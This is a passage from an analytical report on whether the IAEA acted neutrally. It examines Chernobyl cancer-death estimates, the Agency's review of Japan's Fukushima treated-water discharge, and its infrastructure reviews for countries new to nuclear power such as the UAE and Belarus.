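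| Liquidators who worked in 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 | 42,300 |
| Evacuees | 135,000 | 10 | 1,350 | 150 | 10 | 160 | 22,000 |
| Residents of strict control zones | 270,000 | 50 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 100 | 1,600 | 44,500 |
| **First three groups** | 605,000 | 58 | 34,850 | 3,650 | 310 | **3,960** | 108,800 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6,800,000 | 7 | 47,600 | 4,600 | 370 | 4,970 | 824,000 |
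| **All four groups** | 7,405,000 | 11 | 82,450 | 8,250 | 680 | **8,930** | 932,800 |

The release gave 3,940 cancer deaths for the first three groups, 20 fewer than the paper. It then added the deaths of about 50 emergency workers, and of nine children from thyroid cancer, bringing the total to 4,000. It also gave the number of evacuees as 116,000 instead of 135,000, but this hardly affects the total because evacuees account for so few of the deaths.

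The projection is cautious for the people it covers. It implies about 0.11 deaths per person-sievert, roughly twice the usual 0.05. The International Commission on Radiological Protection halves the risk seen in atomic bomb survivors when estimating the effects of low doses or doses received slowly, but Cardis and her colleagues did not. If they had, they would have projected about 2,000 deaths in the first three groups.

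Other choices lowered the figure. The 1996 paper covered only the 200,000 liquidators who worked in the first two years, when doses were highest, although about 600,000 people eventually registered as liquidators. The omission is easy to miss because the three groups in the projection also add up to about 600,000. Russian registers give average doses of just over 30 mSv for liquidators who worked in 1988 and 1989. If the 400,000 omitted liquidators all received that dose, the same risk factor would add roughly 1,400 deaths. The true number is probably smaller, since some were cooks, teachers and interpreters with much lower doses.

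The toll would also have been higher if it had been based on newer dose estimates. The Forum's digest puts the evacuees' average dose at 33 mSv, more than three times the 1996 figure. At that dose, 116,000 evacuees would have about 450 extra deaths instead of 160. The digest gives the 5 million residents of the less contaminated areas an average dose of 10 to 20 mSv, which means roughly 5,000 to 10,000 deaths at the 1996 risk factor.

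There was a good reason to treat the fourth group differently. Cardis and her colleagues warned that, in a group this large, a small error in the average dose becomes a large error in the number of deaths. At the 1996 conference Roger Clarke, the British scientist who chaired the discussion of their paper, advised putting less weight on very low doses and concentrating on the smaller number of people who had received higher ones. That advice would justify listing the 4,970 deaths separately, with a warning, but not leaving them out of a "total". The summary of the same IAEA conference had included these people in its figure of about 6,600 expected cancer deaths among residents of all the contaminated areas. The IAEA had therefore published a figure above 4,000 for residents alone nine years before the release.

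### Why other estimates are higher

In April 2006, *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, by Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, extended the calculation to most of Europe. It estimated about 16,000 deaths by 2065 among 570 million people in 40 countries, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. It left out Turkey, the Caucasus and most of Russia. The average dose over the first twenty years was only 0.5 mSv, compared with about 20 mSv from natural sources.

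Other researchers tried to estimate deaths worldwide. Most started from UNSCEAR's 1988 estimate of a collective dose of about 600,000 person-sieverts. The American physicist Richard Garwin used a risk of 0.04 deaths per person-sievert and put the toll among less exposed people at about 20,000, on top of the 4,000. Garwin later admitted in *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise* that he had wrongly attributed that risk factor to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's figures give 0.057, which makes the toll about 40 per cent higher.

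Fairlie and Sumner (2006), in *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*, predicted 30,000 to 60,000 deaths. Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament, commissioned their report as a reply to the Forum. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* gives an estimate of 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000, excluding thyroid cancers. The Union is an American group that often criticises the nuclear industry's safety record.

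The table sets out the dose and the risk factor behind each estimate:

| Estimate | Population | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Deaths per person-Sv | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 paper, first three groups | 605,000 | 35,000 | 0.11 | 4,000 |
| 1996 paper, all four groups | 7.4 million | 82,000 | 0.11 | 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 570 million in Europe | 335,000 | 0.05 | 16,000 |
| Garwin, before the correction | World | 600,000 | 0.04 | 24,000 |
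| Union of Concerned Scientists | World | 470,000 | 0.057 | 27,000 |
| Fairlie and Sumner | World | 600,000 | 0.05–0.10 | 30,000–60,000 |

The European dose in the table is the average dose multiplied by the population, plus the 15 per cent that people had not yet received by 2005. The Union's dose is its estimated death toll divided by the Academy's risk factor.

The rise from 4,000 to 16,000 comes entirely from counting more people. The later study used a risk factor about half as large as the 1996 paper's, and the older factor would have given about 36,000. The rise from 16,000 to 30,000 comes from using UNSCEAR's worldwide dose, which is nearly twice the European one. The difference between 30,000 and 60,000 comes entirely from the risk factor. Baverstock and Williams also get about 60,000 from UNSCEAR's dose, and note that less than half of those deaths would come from the officially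 contaminated areas.

These estimates are all consistent with the 1996 paper. Anyone who accepts 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people and believes that even the smallest dose carries some risk should also accept a worldwide toll in the tens of thousands.

Greenpeace based its figure of 93,000 deaths on Belarusian cancer statistics instead of doses. The Health Physics Society (2006), an American association of radiation protection specialists, complained that the Greenpeace report implied that Chernobyl had caused every increase in disease, and that its death toll came from a single Russian publication. Cardis and colleagues had found that cancer rates were already rising across Europe before 1986, and that the steeper rise in the most contaminated regions seemed to result mainly from better diagnosis and record-keeping. Spread over UNSCEAR's worldwide dose, 93,000 deaths would mean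 a risk of about 0.16 per person-sievert, about one and a half times the factor in the 1996 paper. The weakness of Greenpeace's method is therefore a bigger problem than the size of its figure.

### Claims of nearly a million deaths

The highest well-known estimate, about 985,000 deaths from the accident up to 2004, comes from a book by Alexey Yablokov, a Russian environmental scientist, and two Belarusian colleagues, Vassily and Alexey Nesterenko. The New York Academy of Sciences published it in English in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Chernobyl Fatalities?* contrasted this estimate with the roughly 9,000 deaths projected in 1996.

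Yablokov and the Nesterenkos compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions, blamed the accident for the difference, and extended the result to other countries. This method is risky because death rates rose sharply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, when incomes and health care collapsed. Regions also differed in age, poverty and drinking habits. The 1996 paper found that the general rise in mortality did not follow the pattern of contamination.

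The claim of 985,000 deaths is also hard to reconcile with the estimated collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts. Each person-sievert would have had to cause about 1.6 deaths, nearly 30 times the US Academy's figure for cancer. For the claim to be right, either the dose estimates or six decades of research on exposed people would have to be badly wrong.

Specialists who reviewed the book were mostly critical. Monty Charles, a British radiation physicist, found its mortality figures contradictory and confusing in a 2010 review for *Radiation Protection Dosimetry*. Balonov argued in the *Journal of Radiological Protection* in 2012 that the book rejected the standard methods of epidemiology, such as checking whether people with higher doses fall ill more often. As the Forum's former scientific secretary, he was defending his own work, but the objection is sound, because without a link between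 dose and disease, nobody can separate the effects of radiation from those of the Soviet collapse.

### Why UNSCEAR gives no total

In *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), UNSCEAR declined to predict how many deaths low doses would cause because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. At doses of a few millisieverts, any figure depends on extrapolation. The committee objected to using the linear no-threshold model to forecast deaths, but not to using it as a basis for safety limits.

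A worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, spread over the roughly 5 billion people alive in 1986, averages 0.12 mSv each, about as much as natural radiation delivers in eighteen days. If doses that small do no harm, the estimates of worldwide deaths are much too high. But they could also be too low. Baverstock and Williams cite an analysis of the atomic bomb survivors which suggested that the risk per unit of dose might be higher at low doses.

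Critics reply that refusing to estimate also introduces bias. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl* argues that there is no other way to estimate the toll, and points out that UNSCEAR belonged to the Forum, which published a projection of this kind. The critics have a point, because readers can easily take a missing estimate to mean that nobody died. A range that starts near zero, with its assumptions stated, would tell them more than no estimate at all. UNSCEAR's objection is also weaker for the early liquidators, whose average dose of 100 mSv is close to the range in which studies have found extra cancers.

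UNSCEAR's position complicates any charge that the IAEA's promotional mandate produced a low count. UNSCEAR has no mandate to promote nuclear energy, yet it was even less willing than the IAEA to estimate deaths among people who received small doses. An honest radiation scientist could have left those deaths out of the count.

### Defending and revising the figure

The IAEA said it had highlighted the figure of 4,000 to counter much higher claims. *Chernobyl's death toll* (Edwards, 2006) quotes an IAEA spokeswoman who called it "a bold action" to publish a new figure "much less than conventional wisdom". It also quotes Zhanat Carr, a radiation scientist at the WHO, who described the release and the report behind it as a "political communication tool" and added, "Scientifically, it may not be the best approach."

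The agencies had a case for communicating boldly, because the Forum's experts considered mental health the largest public health problem caused by the accident. Many residents believed they were doomed, and some drank heavily or ignored the rules about contaminated food as a result. A commentary published by Project Syndicate (2006) argued that alarming death tolls harmed the people they were supposed to help. But to calm residents, the agencies needed to be believed. Baverstock and Williams think that perhaps the biggest failure of the international response was the widespread impression that the IAEA, followed by the WHO, wanted to play down the harm.

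The Forum had a second revised version of its digest in circulation by April 2006. In the summary, the Forum warns that nobody can estimate the deaths "reliably, with any precision", and predicts "up to several thousand" fatal cancers among the most exposed people. The main text keeps the figure of four thousand but explicitly limits it to that group. It also gives 15 thyroid cancer deaths, compared with nine in the release.

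The revised digest gives a number of deaths for the other three groups, but for the 5 million people in less contaminated areas it predicts only that cancer deaths would rise by less than one per cent. The 1996 paper put that rise at about 0.6 per cent, or 4,970 deaths, which is more than in the other three groups combined.

When the WHO published the final health report in April 2006, it gave a higher estimate of up to 9,000 extra cancer deaths among liquidators, evacuees and residents of all the contaminated areas in the three countries. It accepted that the accident would also cause cancers elsewhere in Europe, but considered predictions too uncertain to give a number.

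### The number, the label and the headline

The figure of 4,000 was a reasonable estimate for the three most exposed groups. Halving the risk at low doses would have lowered it, and including the missing liquidators or using the newer dose estimates would have raised it, but none of these changes would have moved it out of the low thousands.

The release's opening sentence wrongly called the figure a total for the accident, though the text further down explained that it applied to the "higher-exposed" populations. "Up to" was also misleading, because the 1996 paper gave central estimates, not upper limits. The release then contrasted the 4,000 with earlier predictions of tens of thousands of deaths, as if the Forum had disproved them. But the same assumptions can produce estimates that high when applied to all of Europe or the world.

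Worse, the agencies' headline offered the "true scale" of the accident and "definitive answers", although the best later estimate for Europe ranged from 6,700 to 38,000 deaths. Even the number of people already dead was unsettled. The release gave "fewer than 50" deaths directly due to radiation, while a UNDP official at the launch spoke of 56, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily. The higher count included 19 survivors of acute radiation sickness who had died in later years, some of them certainly from other causes.

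Two days after the release, in *IAEA deliberately downplays Chernobyl death toll to pave way for nuclear renaissance* (2005), Greenpeace accused the Agency of acting on the industry's behalf. The spokeswoman's remark supports part of this accusation, since it shows that officials chose the figure for its effect on public opinion, but not that they wanted to help sell reactors. Edwards suspected that the IAEA had imposed the wording on the WHO, but offered no evidence.

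The other participants also had reasons to prefer a low number. The governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine could hardly afford the benefits they were paying, and the release recommended ending unnecessary payments in the less contaminated areas. UNDP wanted to replace aid that encouraged dependency with support for small businesses. The WHO also put its name to the release, and the head of its radiation programme, Michael Repacholi, called the Forum's findings "a reassuring message".

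After critics exposed the error, the WHO published the figure of 9,000, but the IAEA still described the Forum's estimate as "a total 4000 deaths" in an article about its dispute with Greenpeace over the twentieth anniversary. The article did not mention that the estimate covered only the most exposed groups. This is better evidence than the original release that the IAEA leaned towards reassurance, because by then its staff had every reason to know what the figure left out.

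## Was the IAEA a neutral reviewer of the Fukushima water discharge?

Unlike the Chernobyl disputes, which were about harm that had already happened, the Fukushima review required the IAEA to judge a plan in advance. Three reactor cores had melted at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. On 4 July 2023, the IAEA concluded that releasing treated radioactive water from the plant into the Pacific would have a "negligible" radiological impact. Japan began the release seven weeks later, over the objections of China and Japan's own fisheries federation.

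Arguments about the IAEA's neutrality often conflate whether the dose estimate is right, whether the Agency examined enough of the decision, and whether it was independent. The estimate could be right even if the Agency was biased, and an independent review could still have been too narrow. Much of the evidence is public, including the *Report on the dialogues between the Government of Japan and the PIF* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which combines a record of Japan's talks with Pacific scientists and the text of the IAEA's 2023 report.

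### What Japan releases

Rain and groundwater leak into the wrecked reactor buildings and mix with melted fuel. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), pumps the water out and removes most of the caesium and strontium. It then runs the water through the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), a series of filters and chemical treatments designed to remove 62 radioactive substances. ALPS cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because the tritium is part of the water molecules. Small amounts of other radioactive substances also remain. Japan and the IAEA call the result "ALPS-treated water", while Chinese state media call it "nuclear-contaminated wastewater". Both names are accurate but incomplete, since the first omits the remaining contamination and the second omits the treatment.

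Before each release, TEPCO stirs a group of tanks, tests the water, and treats it again if anything other than tritium exceeds Japan's limits. It then dilutes the water with seawater and sends it through a tunnel that opens about a kilometre offshore. The diluted water may contain at most 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, and TEPCO may release at most 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year. To release that full amount, it would have to discharge at least 14.7 billion litres of diluted water, enough to fill nearly 6,000 Olympic pools.

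TEPCO has released much less than that. The 25th release, which began on 26 October 2026, involved about 7,800 tonnes of treated water containing 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is about 180,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO had to dilute the water at least 120 times. It was the seventh release of the financial year. If the other six were similar, the seven together contained under 10 trillion becquerels, less than half the limit.

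The tanks are emptying slowly. Japan Today's *170,000 tons of Fukushima plant treated water released in 3 years* reported that TEPCO released 172,700 tonnes in the first three years, but the stored volume fell by only 7.6 per cent, to about 1.24 million tonnes. About 70,000 tonnes of new water must therefore have entered the tanks. At that pace they would take another 36 years to empty, whereas Japan had planned on about 30 years in all.

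### How the review was set up

In April 2021, Japan announced its decision to discharge the water. Its industry minister then asked the IAEA's director general, Grossi, for review missions, support with monitoring, and help in assuring other countries of the project's transparency, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The head of the Agency's safety department signed the terms of reference with Japan on 8 July, so the work was not assigned to the department that promotes nuclear power.

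The terms covered what the water contains, the safety of the discharge, the environmental assessment, the monitoring and the Japanese regulator's supervision. That September the IAEA set up a task force of its own staff and eleven outside experts. The experts came from Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, the Marshall Islands, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Vietnam, and served as individuals rather than representatives of their governments. A senior IAEA official chaired the task force. It visited Japan five times before July 2023 and worked mainly from documents that TEPCO and the Japanese authorities supplied.

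### Is the dose estimate right?

TEPCO calculated the radiation dose from the discharge, and the IAEA checked the calculation. TEPCO modeled a person who spends 2,880 hours a year fishing near the plant, visits the beach, swims, and in one scenario eats about 300 grams of local seafood and seaweed a day. That person would receive between 0.000002 and 0.00004 mSv a year, depending mainly on diet and on which tanks the water came from. The public limit is 1 mSv a year, 25,000 times the highest estimate. An average person receives 0.00004 mSv from natural background radiation about every nine minutes.

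The discharge does not look dangerous under the linear no-threshold model either. If a million people received the highest predicted dose every year for thirty years, the collective dose would be 1.2 person-sieverts. At the usual risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that implies 0.06 cancer deaths.

TEPCO calculated the dose that people who eat a lot of seafood would receive from the water in the first group of tanks. Tritium, the main subject of the public argument, contributes less than 2 per cent of that dose. More than half comes from iodine-129, and most of the rest from carbon-14 and iron-55. TEPCO had not detected any iron-55, but assumed that the water contained as much as its instruments could have missed.

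These proportions help in judging the objections of the Pacific Islands Forum, a group of 18 Pacific governments. The Forum appointed a panel of scientists, who met with Japanese experts six times in 2022 and 2023. Japan's Foreign Ministry wrote the published summary of the panel's views, so it may present them less strongly than the panel would have.

The panel thought Japan had paid too little attention to organically bound tritium, which forms part of living tissue and stays in the body longer than tritium in water. TEPCO had raised flounder and abalone in diluted treated water to show that tritium does not accumulate, but it gave them ordinary feed. The panel pointed out that animals acquire organically bound tritium by eating food exposed to tritium. This was a fair criticism of the experiment. But after discussions with the task force, TEPCO assumed that all the tritium in seafood was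 organically bound, and its dose estimate barely changed. Even if tritium were ten times as harmful as TEPCO assumed, the total dose estimate for the first group of tanks would rise by only about 14 per cent.

The panel had a stronger point about sampling. It wanted Japan to test every tank for every radioactive substance, and it worried about sludge at the bottom of the tanks. Japan and the IAEA replied that TEPCO tests every batch before release, so the contents of the other tanks do not matter until they are due for release. The task force thought it "unnecessary" to consider how well ALPS works. Testing each batch protects people if the tests are accurate, but the total amount of long-lived material that will enter the sea remains uncertain. TEPCO's estimates for three groups of tanks already differ by a factor of five. Still, the error would have to be thousands of times larger than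 that to bring anyone's dose near the limit.

The task force and TEPCO had a similar exchange about the ocean model. The task force encouraged TEPCO to extend the model beyond an area of 490 by 270 kilometres, to show that doses in neighbouring countries would be negligible. TEPCO declined because the discharge would add at most 0.0003 becquerels of tritium per litre at the area's eastern edge, compared with an average of about 0.04 already in the North Pacific. The task force accepted this, but had TEPCO add estimates for carbon-14 and iodine-129. For wildlife, TEPCO modelled only flatfish, crabs and brown seaweed, the three marine reference organisms in international guidance. Three organisms represent an ecosystem only crudely, but the predicted doses were about a million times below the lowest level that warrants closer study under the guidance.

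All these estimates depend on accurate measurements of the water. To check TEPCO's measurements, three IAEA laboratories and four outside ones, in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States, analysed samples taken in March 2022 from the first tanks due for release. They found the measurements accurate and detected no significant radioactive substance that TEPCO had left out of its assessment. The South Korean laboratory is a useful check because the discharge was unpopular in South Korea. But the samples came from tanks that TEPCO considered ready for discharge, so the results provide little evidence about the water still awaiting treatment.

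### What monitoring has found since 2023

The task force returned to Japan five times between the start of the discharge and December 2025. In its first four reports, it found nothing inconsistent with the safety standards, according to *Involvement of the IAEA During and After the Discharge*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge* reported that the task force reached the same conclusion in its fifth report, and that IAEA staff stationed at the plant found tritium far below Japan's limits in 19 batches.

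In September 2024 Japan and the IAEA agreed to expand the monitoring. Under the agreement, experts from China, Russia, South Korea and Switzerland helped choose seafood at a port in Iwaki, in Fukushima Prefecture, on 5 February 2026. Laboratories from those countries, Japan and the IAEA then analysed it separately. The IAEA published the results on 27 November and called them consistent with its 2023 conclusions, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), an automated news summary. A Chinese laboratory had a strong incentive to report any contamination, so its participation makes this check more persuasive than further tests by the IAEA alone. But seafood chosen on a single day is a small sample for a discharge that will last for decades.

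Monitoring cannot confirm a dose as small as 0.00004 mSv, because a few kilometres from the outlet the added tritium is within the normal variation of the sea. It could reveal a large mistake, such as an unnoticed treatment failure, but has not done so in three years. The dose estimate is therefore very probably right that the doses are tiny.

### Was the scope adequate?

Japan had already decided to discharge the water when it asked the IAEA to review that decision, so the 2023 review did not assess whether other ways of dealing with the water were feasible. The choice of question ruled out some answers in advance, as it did in the industry studies of bisphenol A.

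The Agency had looked at the alternatives before its 2021 review, though not closely. In 2013 an IAEA mission advised Japan to examine all the options. Japanese expert committees spent more than six years doing so, studied five methods in detail, and judged evaporation and discharge into the sea the most practical. In April 2020 an IAEA team called this analysis "sufficiently comprehensive" and both methods technically feasible, but it was reviewing a Japanese committee's comparison, not making its own. The Agency therefore began the 2021 review having already approved the reasoning behind the plan.

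The Pacific panel proposed bioremediation, which uses living organisms to clean up pollution, or mixing the water into concrete for structures that few people would touch. Japan answered that bioremediation was unproven. It also said that concrete gives off heat as it sets, which would evaporate some of the tritium, and that salt in the water would weaken the concrete. The process would also produce several million cubic metres of concrete that would count as radioactive waste. These are serious difficulties, but the Japanese government had already chosen discharge when it raised them.

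An independent comparison of the options could have set out the trade-offs of storing the water for longer. Tritium loses half its activity about every twelve years, so sixty years in tanks would remove roughly 97 per cent of it. But iodine-129 and carbon-14, which account for most of the predicted dose, would hardly decay at all, and workers would have to maintain more than a thousand tanks in an earthquake zone. A review that included this comparison might have supported Japan's choice and persuaded more people than one that took the choice as given.

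The sharpest dispute concerns justification, the principle that a practice that adds radiation exposure must do more good than harm. GSG-8, the Agency's guide on protecting the public, says justification goes "far beyond the scope of radiation protection" and must take economic, social and environmental factors into account. The Pacific panel asked how the discharge could pass this test for island states, which would receive no benefit and suffer at least some harm.

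Japan replied that the guide requires a benefit to society as a whole, not to each country. It also argued that the practice to justify was the decommissioning of the entire plant. The IAEA agreed on the second point and cited another of its guides, GSG-9, under which justification applies to "the overall practice and not to individual aspects". Treating the whole clean-up as the practice makes nearly any step in it seem justified, because almost everyone wants Japan to clean up Fukushima Daiichi. If the discharge were the practice, Japan would have to show that releasing the water is better than the alternatives, including for people abroad.

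International standards make the government or its regulator responsible for justifying the discharge, and GSG-8 does not require the IAEA to do so. The Agency was entitled to leave that decision to Japan, but it then claimed too much. Its report states that justification was Japan's responsibility and that the details were outside the report's scope. The Agency had established only that Japan followed a decision-making process about justification. Yet the report concludes that Japan's approach is "consistent with relevant international safety standards", without making an exception for justification, which is one of the ten principles in those standards.

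Japanese officials then used the review to support their case, telling the Pacific panel that it had confirmed their view that the discharge was unlikely to harm people or the environment. The IAEA's report does support that view as far as radiation is concerned, but it did not assess the economic harm, which has been much larger. By August 2026 TEPCO had paid 96.7 billion yen (about $600 million) on some 1,100 compensation claims, including some from fishermen, according to nuclear-news' *Fukushima nuclear wastewater discharge marks three years amid concerns* (2026), which republished a report by a Chinese state broadcaster.

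Much of the loss came from trade restrictions. China banned all Japanese seafood when the discharge began. It partly reopened its market in June 2025, then halted imports again that November during a dispute over Taiwan. The timing suggests politics drove the ban at least as much as measurements did. In August 2026 the head of Japan's fisheries federation said that some countries and regions still restricted Japanese seafood and that lost markets had not fully recovered, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Under GSG-8, the fishermen's losses belong in the calculation of harm even though the doses were negligible.

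### Was the reviewer independent?

In the *Director General's Foreword* to the IAEA's 2023 report, Grossi calls the discharge a national decision and describes the report as "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy". He also promises an "impartial, independent and objective" review for as long as the discharge lasts.

Grossi's earlier statements are harder to reconcile with this. When the Agency announced the terms of reference, before the task force existed, he called Japan's method technically feasible and in line with international practice. He added that reassuring people "that the water poses no threat to them" was of paramount importance (IAEA, 2021). He was speaking of what the experts would be able to verify, but a reviewer who wants to reassure people prefers one answer before the review begins.

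The Agency also advised the project it was reviewing. Its agreement with Japan described the work as "assistance", and TEPCO and the Japanese regulator used the task force's suggestions in their own plans and review, respectively. At the task force's urging, TEPCO included seafood in its estimates of the dose from an accident and calculated the dose on a beach that the public could reach. The advice improved the assessment, but it left the Agency partly judging its own work. Japan's regulator made the final decision on whether TEPCO could start the discharge. The government had separated the regulator from the ministry that promotes nuclear power following the Fukushima accident.

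The outside experts made the task force more diverse, but they only advised the IAEA, and the conclusions were the Agency's. One of them, Abel González of Argentina, was the former IAEA official who had doubted in 1991 that any study could detect late effects of Chernobyl. Liu Senlin, the Chinese member, told Chinese state media after publication that the report was hasty and that the experts' input had been only for reference. His criticism matched his government's position, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it, but it still raises the question of how the Agency dealt with disagreement. The IAEA could have answered that question by publishing a note of each expert's reservations.

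Chinese officials, along with opposition politicians and campaigners in South Korea, accused the Agency of siding with Japan. The most serious allegation came in June 2023, when a South Korean website claimed, on the basis of a supposedly leaked Japanese document, that Japan had paid the Agency more than €1 million. Japan denied it. A document of unknown origin is poor evidence of bribery, and the claim deserves no weight unless someone produces a record of the payment. An openly declared contribution towards the cost of a review would be legal, though it could still make the Agency reluctant to disappoint its donor. If money decided the Agency's findings, China would also have had influence, since its compulsory dues are much larger than Japan's.

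The nuclear industry had an interest in the outcome because nuclear plants around the world routinely discharge tritium into rivers and seas. If the IAEA had found Japan's plan unacceptable, it would have cast doubt on those discharges too, including some from plants it helps governments to run. A body that promotes nuclear power would find that conclusion unwelcome. But the routine discharges also provide decades of experience with releasing tritium, which is a legitimate reason for confidence.

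The review's scope was narrow probably more because the IAEA needed an invitation than because of its mandate to promote nuclear energy. Japan decided when to ask for a review and what to ask about, which would have limited any other international reviewer too. The mandate may help explain why the IAEA accepted the limit so readily and why Grossi praised the discharge method before the review began. In 2021, Japan and the IAEA could have given sceptical governments a say in the terms of reference, as they later let Chinese experts take part in the sampling.

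## Does IAEA help for countries new to nuclear power put safety first?

Japan invited the IAEA to review a plan it had already adopted. A government that wants its first nuclear power plant can ask for the Agency's help years earlier, before it has decided to build. Advice can do the most good or harm at that stage. The country can still train a regulator first or drop the idea, but the mandate to promote nuclear energy could lead the Agency to encourage a country that could not run a plant safely.

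The IAEA guides countries new to nuclear power through its Milestones Approach, which it first published in 2007. The Division of Nuclear Power, on the promotional side of the organisation, prepared the latest edition, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024).

### From first study to first reactor

The approach has three phases, each ending in a milestone. In Phase 1 a country studies whether nuclear power would suit it. If it decides to go ahead, it spends Phase 2 preparing to sign a contract and Phase 3 building the plant and learning to run it. The Agency expects the three phases to take at least 10 to 15 years for a large plant. It also warns that each plant commits a country for about a century, from construction to waste disposal.

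In every phase, the country has to make progress on 19 issues, including nuclear safety, emergency planning, finance and the role of local industry. The table shows what it should have in place at each milestone for some of the most important of these issues.

| | Milestone 1: ready to decide | Milestone 2: ready to seek a contract | Milestone 3: ready to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulator | Plans for a nuclear law and an independent regulator | The law in force, and a regulator able to license sites and designs | A regulator able to inspect the running plant and enforce the rules |
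| Operator | Options for who will own and run the plant | An owner able to manage the project | A trained and licensed operator |
| Accidents | Recognition that a large release is possible | Key safety requirements ready for the contract | Tested emergency plans and accident insurance |
| Funding | Estimates of costs and possible sources of money | A financing plan | Enough income to run the plant safely |
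| Waste | Plans to pay for it | A strategy for waste and used fuel | A secure source of money for storage and disposal |
| Grid | A study of its size and reliability | Funded plans for upgrades | Completed upgrades |

Nuclear safety is second on the IAEA's list of issues for countries new to nuclear power, after the government's "national position", but the Agency says the order does not reflect importance. Safety therefore has no formal priority, though in practice several other issues on the list, including radiation protection and the regulatory framework, also support safety.

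Some of the requirements could rule a country out. If a single reactor supplies more than 10 per cent of a grid's capacity, the grid may be hard to control when the reactor suddenly shuts down. A country that wants a 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of at least 10,000 megawatts, or detailed studies showing that a smaller grid could handle a sudden shutdown.

A country that stops at the first milestone will have spent relatively little. The Agency estimates that preparing a country, excluding physical works such as grid upgrades, costs 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a contract for two 1,000-megawatt reactors. About 15 per cent of that spending comes in Phase 2 and over 80 per cent in Phase 3, which leaves less than 5 per cent for Phase 1. For a $10 billion contract, the country would spend less than $50 million before deciding whether to continue.

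The Agency also tells newcomers to keep their regulator independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy, because experience shows that this is best for safety and credibility.

### How a review works

A country can ask the Agency to check its progress through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR). The IAEA's *Guidelines for Preparing and Conducting an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2017) sets out the procedure. The government normally writes to the head of the Department of Nuclear Energy. It then assesses itself on all 19 issues and submits its evidence. Agency staff ask for more if the evidence is insufficient, and make a short visit to agree on the terms of the mission, including the team's members.

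The main team usually has eight to eleven members, some from the Agency's staff and some from outside it, but none from the host country. They interview officials for seven working days in a Phase 1 review and eleven in Phase 2. Before leaving, they agree with their hosts on a draft report containing recommendations, suggestions and good practices that other countries could copy. After that, the government may correct factual errors but cannot change the recommendations.

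The head of the Department of Nuclear Energy approves the final report, and the Agency publishes it unless the government objects in writing within three months. A smaller team should return 18 to 30 months after the main visit. It marks each recommendation as completed, in progress or not acted on, and makes no new recommendations.

The reviewers do not license the plant, rank suppliers or tell a country to stop. The Agency says a review is neither an audit nor an endorsement, and that nobody should treat it as a "release stamp". The review is also deliberately limited in depth. For example, the team can check that a country has looked for sites and set criteria for choosing one, but it leaves specialist missions to assess the quality of that work.

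Some governments nevertheless want the IAEA's endorsement. The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, a 2021 study of the first ten years of missions, reports that some countries ask for a mission early to find out what they still have to do, while others wait until they have done most of the work and use the findings to show that they are ready for the next phase.

The Agency carried out 30 missions in 21 countries between 2009 and April 2020. Later published reports and two missions in 2026 bring the total to at least 40 missions in 26 countries, counting return visits. Governments have become more willing to publish. According to the list on the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* web page, the public can read only 7 of the 21 reports from 2009 to 2016, but 8 of the 9 from 2017 to April 2020, all except Saudi Arabia's. No report is available for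 Bangladesh or Turkey, although both went on to build reactors.

### The United Arab Emirates and Belarus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Belarus were the first two countries to complete the Milestones Approach for a new nuclear programme. Both had chosen a supplier before their first review. The UAE signed a contract with a South Korean consortium in December 2009, and its Phase 2 review came in 2011. Belarus had its first review in 2012. The IAEA reported that Belarus had by then signed agreements with Russia for two reactors, their fuel and staff training. That review covered Phases 1 and 2 together, so the Agency was assessing Belarus's readiness for a decision it had already made.

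In the UAE, the 2011 team praised how the regulator and the utility worked together without compromising the regulator's independence, according to Antara News' *IAEA review finds UAE nuclear power programme progressing well*. The IAEA (2011) announced that a separate Agency team had reviewed the regulator that year and was impressed by how quickly the UAE had set it up.

The UAE then hosted the world's first Phase 3 review, in June 2018. The team made ten recommendations and seven suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*. The IAEA said the main gap was that the operating company had not finished its preparations. The first reactor did not start up until August 2020, which gave the operator time to prepare. That delay cannot be credited to the review alone, because the power to withhold a licence belonged to the Emirati regulator, not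 the IAEA.

In Belarus the 2012 team made 16 recommendations, including revising the nuclear law to deal properly with radioactive waste and strengthening the regulator, according to UN News' *UN atomic agency praises Belarus’ progress on nuclear power programme*. The IAEA said Belarus had already carried out some of them when it received the final report. But four years later, with the plant under construction, another team found the regulator still needed more resources and technical capacity, the IAEA reported.

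The Phase 3 review of Belarus took place in February and March 2020, while engineers were finishing the last major tests before loading fuel. The team made seven recommendations, according to belarus-economy.by's *BELNPP* (2020), and the IAEA said the legal and regulatory framework still needed improvement. The plant's operator, Belarusian NPP, later said work on the recommendations had begun before the report arrived. The first reactor was supplying electricity by November, but it was only in February 2021 that NucNet's *Government Approves Implementation Of IAEA Review Recommendations* (2021) reported that the government had approved a plan for carrying out the recommendations.

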